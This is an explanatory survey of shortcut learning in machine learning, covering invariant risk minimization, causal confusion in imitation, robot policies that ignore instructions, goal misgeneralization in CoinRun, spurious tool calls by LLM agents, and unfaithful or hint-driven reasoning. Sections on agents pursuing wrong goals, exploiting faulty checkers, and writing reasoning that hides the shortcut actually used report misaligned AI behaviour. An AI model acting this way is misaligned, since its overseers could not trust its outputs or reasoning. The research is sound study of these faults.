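IRM is meant to remove shortcuts whose strength varies across environments, and most of DomainBed doesn't test this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environments change how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. A sketch of a dog has less texture than a photograph of one, but no cue that indicates a dog in photographs indicates a different animal in sketches. These datasets therefore show that IRM isn't a general improvement on ordinary training, but they are weak evidence about whether it can remove such shortcuts.

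Newer results fit this reading. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM still trails ordinary training on PACS, with 81.1% accuracy against 83.8%, and the gap is largest on sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the environments in such benchmarks are not well separated, and that large pretrained models may already have seen similar images.

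Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on shortcuts in text. The tasks were judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances. For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and selecting examples in which a feature and the label agreed. They made the shortcut stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed it in the test data. For the selected examples, the feature and label agreed 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other.

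IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse in all nine on data like the training set, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. These results are good evidence that IRM can work when the environments expose the cue, and that the kind of causal structure behind the cue matters less.

The conditions favoured the method, though, because the researchers designed the environments to differ in the cue. They also reversed the cue in the test data, which does the most damage to the accuracy of a model that relies on it. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the experiment is weak evidence about the nonlinear failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues described. When they used actors' names as the shortcut, they had to set the penalty carefully because a name can also carry relevant meaning.

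Grunenwald and colleagues also describe earlier work that treated the text genres in MultiNLI as environments. IRM helped little with these environments, but more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

### When the method is worth trying

IRM is most useful when a developer knows where each example came from but not which cue to worry about. If the cue is known and someone can label it, balancing the groups or using group DRO on them is simpler and has a better record.

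The environments have to differ in the strength of the cue. Random halves of one dataset don't meet this requirement, because every correlation is equally strong in both. Data from different hospitals can have the same problem. If the hospitals all take portable machines to their sickest patients, the marker will look as stable as the disease. The developer can easily check any cue that can be recorded by calculating how often it agrees with the label at each hospital.

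The link between the core feature and the label also has to be the same in every environment. If radiologists at one hospital call faint shadows pneumonia and those at another don't, the link between shadows and the label will vary, and IRM may discard it. The link can also vary because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose a shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. Where 80% of patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has a 92% chance of pneumonia, but where 20% are ill, the chance is 43%. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the labels balanced for this reason, and a developer can balance them by sampling equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each hospital.

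A relation that holds in every environment may still be the wrong one to use. For example, the misleading link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records could hold at every hospital in the data, and IRM would then keep it.

Choosing λ by accuracy at the training hospitals will favour a small penalty and keep the shortcut. A labelled validation set from a hospital where the suspected cues are weak or reversed is better, with a different hospital kept for the final test. The developer should tune ordinary training on the same validation set with the same number of attempts, because much of IRM's apparent advantage on Coloured MNIST came from how researchers chose its settings.

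## Systems that learn to act from experts or rewards

A system that acts affects its own later inputs, because every move in a game or turn of a steering wheel leads to a new situation, whereas a classifier's answer about one X-ray usually has no effect on which X-ray it receives next. The acting system's *policy*, the learned rule that chooses its actions, can therefore itself cause distribution shift, as it did in the chess program NeuroChess.

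Suppose a driving policy copies a human and makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions on recorded drives. If a single mistake takes the car somewhere the human never went, only 37% of drives with 100 decisions will stay within situations the human encountered. The policy will still score 99% on held-out recordings, because every situation in them comes from the human's driving.

### A queen sacrifice in numbers

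Suppose a queen sacrifice is legal in 10,000 chess positions and wins in 100 of them. An expert plays it in 90 of those 100 positions and in 10 others, where it loses. The expert's games therefore contain 100 sacrifices, 90% of which win. If the sacrifice were played in all 10,000 positions, it would win 1% of the time.

Suppose also that the expert wins 60% of the games played without a queen sacrifice. A program that scores moves by their win rate in the records will score the sacrifice higher and give away its queen whenever the rules allow. A program that copies how often the expert sacrifices will make this mistake less often. If it can't tell the positions apart, it will sacrifice in a random 1% of them and win about one in 100 of the games in which it does so.

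The error disappears if the program has access to the information the expert used and can represent it. Suppose the program's records include a feature that shows whether a sacrifice wins by force. All 90 sacrifices with the feature won, and none of the 10 without it did, so scoring moves by their results gives the right answer in both cases. But the information has to be in a form the program can use. A chessboard shows everything the expert looked at, but a program that can't calculate several moves ahead won't find the forced win.

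Self-play supplies the failures missing from the expert's records. If the program sacrifices in random positions and adds these games to the records, the combined win rate drops below 60% after 51 sacrifices, and the program stops preferring the move. It will then also fail to sacrifice in the 100 positions where the sacrifice wins, unless it learns to recognise them.

Often the expert relies on information that nobody recorded. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline pricing. The experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, and an imitator can partly infer these from earlier prices. But the recorded prices also reflect changes in operating costs that the experts didn't know about, which an imitator shouldn't treat as decisions. The method looks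 for a policy whose average error is zero given only the history from before the current cost change began to matter. This requires the cost changes to affect prices additively and to stop mattering after a known number of steps. Without further assumptions, an expert's policy generally can't be recovered from such records.

### Imitating winners who were lucky

Some methods, such as Decision Transformer, train a policy on recorded games and their results, then use it to generate the actions that usually go with a high score. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this approach fails when the high scores came partly from luck.

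Their simplest example is a game with three actions, which the recorded player chose equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, so its other outcomes must average −6. Among the recorded plays that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A policy that aims for a score of 1 copies those proportions and earns on average

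2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The losing gambles are missing from the examples the policy copies, much as the rejected sacrifices are missing from the grandmaster's games. But seeing what the player saw wouldn't help here, because nothing in the game indicates beforehand whether the gamble will succeed. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. When Paster and colleagues increased the data for a version of the puzzle game 2048 from 5% to 100% of five million recorded steps, the policy did no better.

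Paster et al. (2022) prove that a policy trained to produce a requested outcome can do so reliably only if the outcome is independent of the environment's randomness. Their remedy, ESPER, therefore sorts the recorded games into groups that depend on the player's actions but not on luck. It labels each game with its group's average score and trains the policy on those labels. In the gambling game, a group could contain all the games in which the player chose the same action. The gamble's label would then be −2.5, and a request for a score of 1 would produce the safe action.

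The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning, an established alternative, estimates the value of each action from the records.

| Task | Imitation of high scores | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for imitation is doubtful because, according to the same paper's text, the policy could not average more than 0.2. ESPER also has to learn a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

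### Causal confusion

An imitator can also mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from video of the windshield and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on and ignores pedestrians.

Suppose the driver starts or stops braking in one video frame out of 20. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is already on will match the driver in 95% of the recorded frames. But when the policy drives the car, it starts with the brake released and the light off, so it never brakes.

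Covering the dashboard fixes the problem, even though the light on it helps predict what the driver in the recording will do. Once the policy is driving, the light no longer helps, because it shows only what the policy itself has just done.

de Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In three Atari games, for example, they printed it on the screen as a small number. All the policies learned to predict held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to play well or never did. In Pong, the extra information lowered the error on held-out demonstrations and also lowered the score in actual play.

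An earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V compared a policy that saw the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, but when it drove, it covered 46% less distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot, so the size of that difference is uncertain. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often hurts imitation in newer robots.

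### Finding the real causes by intervention

Recordings of the driver can't always settle whether the light causes the braking, but an experiment can. Someone could switch the light on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. de Haan and colleagues propose a practical version of this:

1. Split the input into separate features, such as speed, distance to a pedestrian and the brake light. For images, a second network does this.
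2. Train one network with random subsets of the features hidden, and tell it which ones are hidden. It then contains a policy for every subset.
3. Let policies for different subsets act, and record the total reward each one earns.
4. Estimate from these totals how much each feature helps or hurts, try more of the promising subsets, and keep the best.

If an expert is available, step 3 can instead be to collect the situations where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so step 4 uses a linear regression with one weight per feature. A feature like the brake light should get a negative weight, because the policies that take it as input drive badly.

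On two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, letting the policies act identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked and took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert to label the situations the imitator encounters. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, letting the policies act improved all three scores, but asking the expert didn't help.

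The method depends heavily on its first step. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's features together, the reward after 20 expert answers fell from −140 to −165 (higher is better). They had also planted the misleading feature themselves, so the experiments are weaker evidence about real driving, where developers don't start with a clean list of features. Trying out bad policies can also cause harm on a road, though it is harmless in Pong.

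Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both the trials and the questions. The developer only needs to control how each demonstration starts, for example by varying the distance to the pedestrian. The driver has not yet acted at the first moment, so the brake light can't reflect an earlier decision. If the starting distance affects the driver's braking but no part of the starting situation affects the light, the method hides the light from the imitator. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method never hides a feature the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that misleading features don't influence the expert and that the statistical tests give correct results.

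Demonstrators can also explain their actions to the robot. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup. If a bowl always stands beside the cup in the demonstrations, the arm may learn to go to the place beside the bowl. In the paper's method, people attach markers to the objects that matter and say what they are doing, and training uses both to filter the camera images. The markers are removed after training. Robots trained this way did better than those trained by several existing methods, particularly in new situations, and people spent less time teaching them.

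### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Many newer robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers build them from pretrained models that already handle images and text, but the robots may still not follow the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such models in simulation to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in separate collections, and the models apparently matched the scene to the Coke collection.

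Ordinary tests can almost completely miss that a model ignores its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the picture alone usually revealed the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that models given an empty or different instruction still carry out the familiar task for the scene.

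The training data explain much of this. Open X-Embodiment, the collection that Xing and colleagues studied, has over a million recorded episodes, but it combines many smaller datasets that each contain few scenes and viewpoints and hardly overlap. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the link between task and viewpoint as

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33.

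The improvement is smaller than that drop suggests, because the viewpoint still shows which dataset a scene belongs to and so still rules out half the tasks. Overlap between the datasets, such as recording the same task from viewpoints in both, breaks the link between viewpoint and task. Xing and colleagues also recommend this.

The best test is to combine the two features in ways that training didn't. If training paired task A with viewpoint A and task B with viewpoint B, the developer should ask for task A from viewpoint B and task B from viewpoint A. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues ran this test in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) and counted how often each robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction. Models trained on the same data behaved very differently. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never took the shortcut. Replacing its pretrained component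 with one from another model family generally made it worse, and the version whose replacement had the best general benchmark scores often took the shortcut. A robot can also avoid the shortcut and still fail at the requested task, as a version of SmolVLA without pretraining on actions sometimes did.

Gerigk and colleagues traced the shortcut through the models' layers by blocking one source of information at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned action towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In the more robust models, later layers used the instruction to correct this. Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier trained to predict the task from the image signals, and trains the visual part of the model to make those predictions fail. The image signals keep changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable cue. They report that this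 often removed the shortcut entirely, in simulation and on real robots.

Rebalancing also works for robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each movement usually came with a particular background colour. A method that estimates which demonstrations cause failures identified the horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After rebalancing, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Another method, which compared failed attempts with successful ones, wrongly attributed the failures to the book on top, the cue the robot should have used to choose its movement.

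Making a robot rely more on the instruction can create a different shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robots in which the instruction triggers a memorised movement, whether or not the object is where it was in training. A test that crosses task with viewpoint would not reveal this if the objects stay in place, so the developer should also move them.

### The agent that ran past the coin

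Shortcuts also arise when a system has no expert to copy. In *reinforcement learning*, a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which was at the far right in every training level.

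When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and dodging enemies. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They argue that this can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can do more harm.

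The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. More practice couldn't separate the two goals, because the agent never lost reward for going right. Self-play helped NeuroChess only because its opponent could exploit a badly placed queen.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so a success rate means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated one by making the coin invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could just reflect better skill at staying alive, but without the baseline, someone might have concluded from the 59% that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

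Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that the coin's position doesn't have to vary across the whole level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find them throughout the level.

In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, the target was a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Training hadn't distinguished colour from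 shape, so choosing the gem is arguably a mistake only if the developer wanted lines.

An agent can also learn to treat a useful step as a goal in itself. In one game, an agent was rewarded for using keys to open chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

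The training method used a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were a partly misleading guide to what the agent had learned. They were high at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The highest estimate was just in front of the end wall, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to go right, which is a different shortcut from the critic's.

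### Tool calls that the task doesn't need

Language model agents can use tools such as web search, and they often learn when to use them through reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether training could teach a model to call a tool because of irrelevant text in the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code.

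They then planted a cue in every factual question and in none of the maths problems. They used three cues, each in a separate training run: a made-up web index number, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. Afterwards, the researchers tested the model with and without the cue on maths problems where web search doesn't help. These came from the same source as the training problems (DeepMath) and from a set of easier school problems (GSM8K).

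| Cue | Extra searches, DeepMath | Change in accuracy | Extra searches, GSM8K | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | +21.7 | −8.6 | +9.5 | −11.8 |
| Web index number | +19.9 | −0.6 | +39.2 | −1.4 |
| Reference tag | +7.7 | −1.4 | +20.1 | −2.8 |

All figures are percentage points. In models trained without a cue, adding the same text raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

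With the web index number, the search rate on school problems rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The model searched, then solved the problem without using the results. A test or reward based only on final answers would have missed the shortcut almost entirely. The developer therefore has to test the model's decisions by recording every tool call and comparing the rates with and without the cue. An unneeded search only wastes time and money, but the same fault would be more serious in an agent that can delete files.

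The answer-tag instruction reduced accuracy, but not all of the drop was due to the shortcut. The instruction lowered the model's accuracy on DeepMath by 3.6 points even before training.

### Why only one tool acquired a shortcut

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They planted cues that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, in the maths problems, and tested whether the model then ran Python on factual questions. Python use rose only slightly, by at most 5.2 points, and a model trained without the cue showed an increase of 4.1 points on the same comparison.

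During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. If that is right, making agents more capable could make them more prone to such shortcuts.

The meaning of the cue could also explain the shortcuts, so a further test swapped the cues. Programming cues in the factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. Search cues in the maths problems had no meaningful effect on Python use. The strong shortcuts therefore needed both a tool the model learned to use and a cue that suggested that tool.

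"Learned to use well" may be slightly inaccurate, because the untrained model already solved about 90% of the school problems. Search differed in that the model got better at it during training. This fits the training method, in which the model attempts each question eight times and training reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. If searching makes an attempt succeed, training strengthens search in response to everything in the prompt, including the cue, whereas if Python makes no difference to the score, training does little to strengthen its use. The experiment compares only two tools, with one training run per condition, so it is suggestive evidence for either description.

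The researchers also weakened the correlation for the answer-tag instruction:

| Share of questions with the cue that are factual | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | +0.0 | +0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | +0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut almost disappears as the correlation falls from 80% to 70%. At 50% the cue predicts nothing, so the 2.1 points there show roughly how much the results vary by chance. The drop is much larger than that, but it comes from one cue and 30 training steps, so it doesn't show that a 70% correlation is safe in general.

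### Rewarding the decision as well as the answer

Yang and colleagues changed the reward to remove the shortcut. They used another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question. A correct answer added 1 to the reward and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5, so a correct answer with two unnecessary calls received a reward of 0.

This brought the search rate on maths problems down to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. Accuracy was about the same as in models trained without a cue, or slightly higher. The result makes sense, because the judge penalises the decision that the ordinary reward did not cover. But it depends on the judge, which is also a learned model and can have shortcuts of its own.

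A model that had stopped searching altogether would get a perfect score on this measure for maths problems, where search is never needed. Before using this reward, a developer should check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

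## Large pretrained models and reward models

Most developers now start from a model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of text or images. This *pretraining* should weaken shortcuts, because a broad collection contains more cases in which any one cue fails, and it can teach a model the core features before the model trains on the developer's own data.

Some of the evidence supports this. On HANS, a test set on which three shortcuts for language inference give the wrong answer, GPT-4 did far better in 2024 than BERT had in 2019. But the large pathology models that de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested in 2025 still strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from.

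A cue can predict the label poorly in pretraining data but well in the data used for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Suppose the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time in one source of data and 50% of the time in all the others. If that source supplies a tenth of the pretraining data, the overall agreement is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 50 = 54.5%, so the cue is almost useless. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on that source alone, the cue is right 95% of the time again.

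### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning can make a language model associate a sentence pattern with a subject. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models already trained on trillions of words and word fragments. They fine-tuned the models on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book. Each kind of fact had its own pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately neutral, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

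They then changed either the words or the pattern and measured how often the model still completed the sentence with the right name. The table shows the results for the versions of OLMo-2 trained to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, opposite meaning | Usual pattern, random words | Reworded | Pattern of another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 53% | 42% |
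| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 40% |

Larger models handled rewording better, but they did no better when a sentence followed the pattern typical of another kind of fact. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models rely on sentence patterns, and that neither larger size nor instruction tuning prevents this.

The experiment shows that pretraining on trillions of words doesn't stop a model from picking up a new cue. It is weaker evidence of a fault in the models, because the neutral wording made the cue the main sign of which answer was wanted in this data, so using it was reasonable. For example, a sentence that says only that a writer has "an established relationship" with something could end with a country, a religion or a prize.

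In the paper's most striking example, a model answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This result was unusual, because sentences made of random words usually failed to elicit the expected answer in the systematic test.

To test existing models, Shaib and colleagues take prompt templates from a dataset that the model probably trained on. They put each input into templates from its own subject and from other subjects, and write four variants of each, using synonyms, antonyms, random words or a different sentence structure. A model that relies on meaning should do well on the synonym and restructured variants, whichever subject the template came from.

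On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% with synonyms in the usual templates and 48% with synonyms in templates from elsewhere. On a set of language-inference problems, its score fell from 61% to 46%. The score of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from April 2025, fell only from 84% to 81% on the inference problems. Its results for tweets vary widely, but all eight scores are multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that they come from very few prompts. GPT-4o, from 2024, showed signs of relying on the usual templates for tweets, as OLMo-2 did.

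Some of these drops may occur simply because a template written for another task asks the question less clearly. But Shaib and colleagues also report that unusual sentence patterns can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so developers have reason to run the test on newer models. As a remedy, they suggest varying sentence structure within each subject. Robot developers can similarly record the same task from several viewpoints.

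### Size helps more when the data contradict the shortcut

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied model size and data together. They trained small networks from scratch on logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C", and the network had to decide whether a given statement followed from them.

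Randomly generated logic puzzles contain shortcuts. The more often the statement to be proved appears in a puzzle, the more likely it is to be provable (correlation 0.43). Vompa and Tammet therefore made a near-copy of each puzzle with the opposite answer, for example by removing a rule the proof needs and adding a harmless one. The correlation was −0.30 in the copies and 0.08 in the combined data.

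With this data and two other changes to training, deeper networks that answered immediately were nearly as accurate as networks that wrote out the proof. Writing out the proof was still necessary when it was longer than those in training. The near-copies raised the accuracy of immediate answers by 7.1 percentage points when the network had also learned to write proofs. When it had not, they made no clear difference on puzzles of familiar size but helped on larger puzzles with longer proofs.

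These networks are tiny and weren't trained on ordinary text, so we can't infer much from the result about how large a commercial model has to be. But the result is consistent with the OLMo-2 experiment. Adding parameters didn't help when the training data always rewarded the pattern, while adding layers helped when the data penalised the shortcut.

### When the written steps don't produce the answer

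Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers can check this reasoning for shortcuts, but they may miss some because the final answer need not depend on the written steps.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced this fault in small networks. Each example was a sum in arithmetic that wraps around at 97, followed by one written step and the answer:

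2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

Researchers changed the written step to test whether the answer depends on it. If 18 becomes 40, a network that calculates from the step answers 21, while one that works from the question still answers 96 because it doesn't use the step.

Networks trained on clean examples calculated the final answer from the written step. Wang and colleagues then replaced some of the written steps in the training data with random numbers but kept the correct final answers. The networks still followed the step up to a certain level of noise, and increasingly ignored it above that level. Some networks first learned to use the step and then, later in training, to skip it.

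This is the trade-off between predictivity and availability again. The written step is easier to use than the question because it leaves one operation instead of two, but it is less reliable because it can contain errors. When the researchers used harder questions with three operations, the networks were less prone to skip the step. Simplicity bias therefore encouraged the networks to use their written reasoning here, though in photographs it often leads them to rely on the background.

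A model can skip a reasoning step and still base its answer on the question, which is legitimate. But it can just as easily take the shortcut of using a hint in the prompt, while its written steps look like ordinary reasoning.

### Take the hint away

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define *shortcut reasoning* by an experiment. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes only while a hint or a flaw in the checker is present. They created such cases in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways. For maths problems these were:

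- **Open hint:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is correct.
- **Hidden hint:** the number given as the question's index is the answer. The model learns to use it during reinforcement learning.
- **Faulty checker:** the program that marks answers during training also accepts any number divisible by 5.

For the two hints, the researchers remove the hint and ask the question again. For the faulty checker, they regrade the same answer with a correct checker. If an answer first marked right is now marked wrong, they count the reasoning as a shortcut, however sensible its steps look.

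This is a good counterfactual test, but repeating the question only once without the hint can mislead. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a hard problem in 40% of attempts. After succeeding with the hint, it will fail without it 60% of the time by chance. A developer whose model gives varying answers should ask each version many times and compare the success rates.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a sign of shortcuts that doesn't require knowing the hint. They cut the written reasoning off after each step, make the model answer at once, and measure the spread of its probabilities with the *entropy*

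H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible continuation. If four are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.24 bits, so the model has practically decided. A model that takes the hint tends to be this certain from the first steps, whereas one that works the problem out becomes certain gradually.

The next table compares their method, ConfLens, with GPT-4o reading the written steps and with TRACE, an earlier method that also cuts the reasoning short. It gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that get flagged (1 is perfect).

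| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reads the steps | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, open hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Maths, hidden hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maths, faulty checker | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, open hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Early certainty is clearly more informative than the text when the model has learned the shortcut in training. ConfLens is at least about ten times faster than TRACE. But none of the three is much use on code problems with an open hint. If half the answers were shortcuts, flagging every answer would score 0.67.

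Easy questions will probably cause false alarms, because a model that remembers the answer also decides early. The maths experiments used only hard questions, so they don't show how often this happens. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which outside auditors often can't get.

### Editing the weights of a reasoning model

Some failures in reasoning come from irrelevant information in the problem. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, reduce them without any retraining:

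1. Add an irrelevant condition to a maths problem, so that the correct answer stays the same. Collect 20 problems that the model solves only without the addition.
2. Compare the model's internal states on the two versions. The typical difference gives a direction d, scaled to length 1. They compute one direction from the places where the addition most changes the next word, and another from the average over the whole response.
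3. Find the neurons and attention heads (the parts that combine information from different places in the text) that push the internal state in these directions.
4. Replace the output weights W of those parts with W − d(d · W), so that they can no longer push that way.

The group-based method P-ClArC also removes a direction from a network's internal state, but it has to do so every time the network runs, whereas here the developer edits the weights once.

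Across five open models and five sets of maths problems, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on the problems with irrelevant conditions and by 2 points on the original problems. The relative gap between the two accuracies shrank from 17.6% to 2.5%. The table gives the averages for two of the models, along with those for the best rival method that Fu and colleagues adapted to the task.

| Model | Version | Original problems | With irrelevant conditions |
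|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Unedited | 75.4% | 66.4% |
| | Steer2Edit | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| | SWEET | 78.1% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Unedited | 60.0% | 46.1% |
| | Steer2Edit | 65.4% | 56.4% |
| | SWEET | 63.3% | 61.5% |

These are large gains from 20 pairs of problems, but it is less certain that the edit removed a reliance on spurious correlations. Fu and colleagues found that the unedited models used the irrelevant condition in their solutions, and also expressed doubt about correct steps and revised them. The second behavior may lower accuracy because a model that keeps revising can reach the limit of 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments) per response before it finishes. The test problems contained the same type of irrelevant condition as the 20 pairs, so the results don't show whether the edit would help against a misleading hint.

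In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the training instead. They give less weight to an example if its gradient (the change it would make to the model's parameters) points away from what would help on a trusted validation set, or if the gradient comes mostly from the answer rather than the reasoning steps. They also remove part of the gradient from such examples.

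One detail of that last step looks wrong. For any example whose gradient has a cosine similarity below 0.3 with the validation gradient, the formula removes the component along the validation gradient. That component is harmful when the similarity is negative, such as −0.2, but at 0.2 it is the only part that was helping. The method also assumes a validation set in which the shortcut fails, which developers don't have if they don't know what the shortcut is.

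### How length and agreement become proxies for quality

A program can mark a maths answer, but not advice or an essay. For such tasks, developers train a *reward model* to score the outputs of another model. People, or sometimes an AI model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

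P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Suppose that when two answers are equally correct and one is 100 words longer, people prefer the longer one 80% of the time, perhaps because it explains more. Under the formula, 100 extra words are then worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points. Suppose also that when two answers have the same length and only one is correct, people prefer the correct one 88% of the time. Correctness is then worth 2.0 points.

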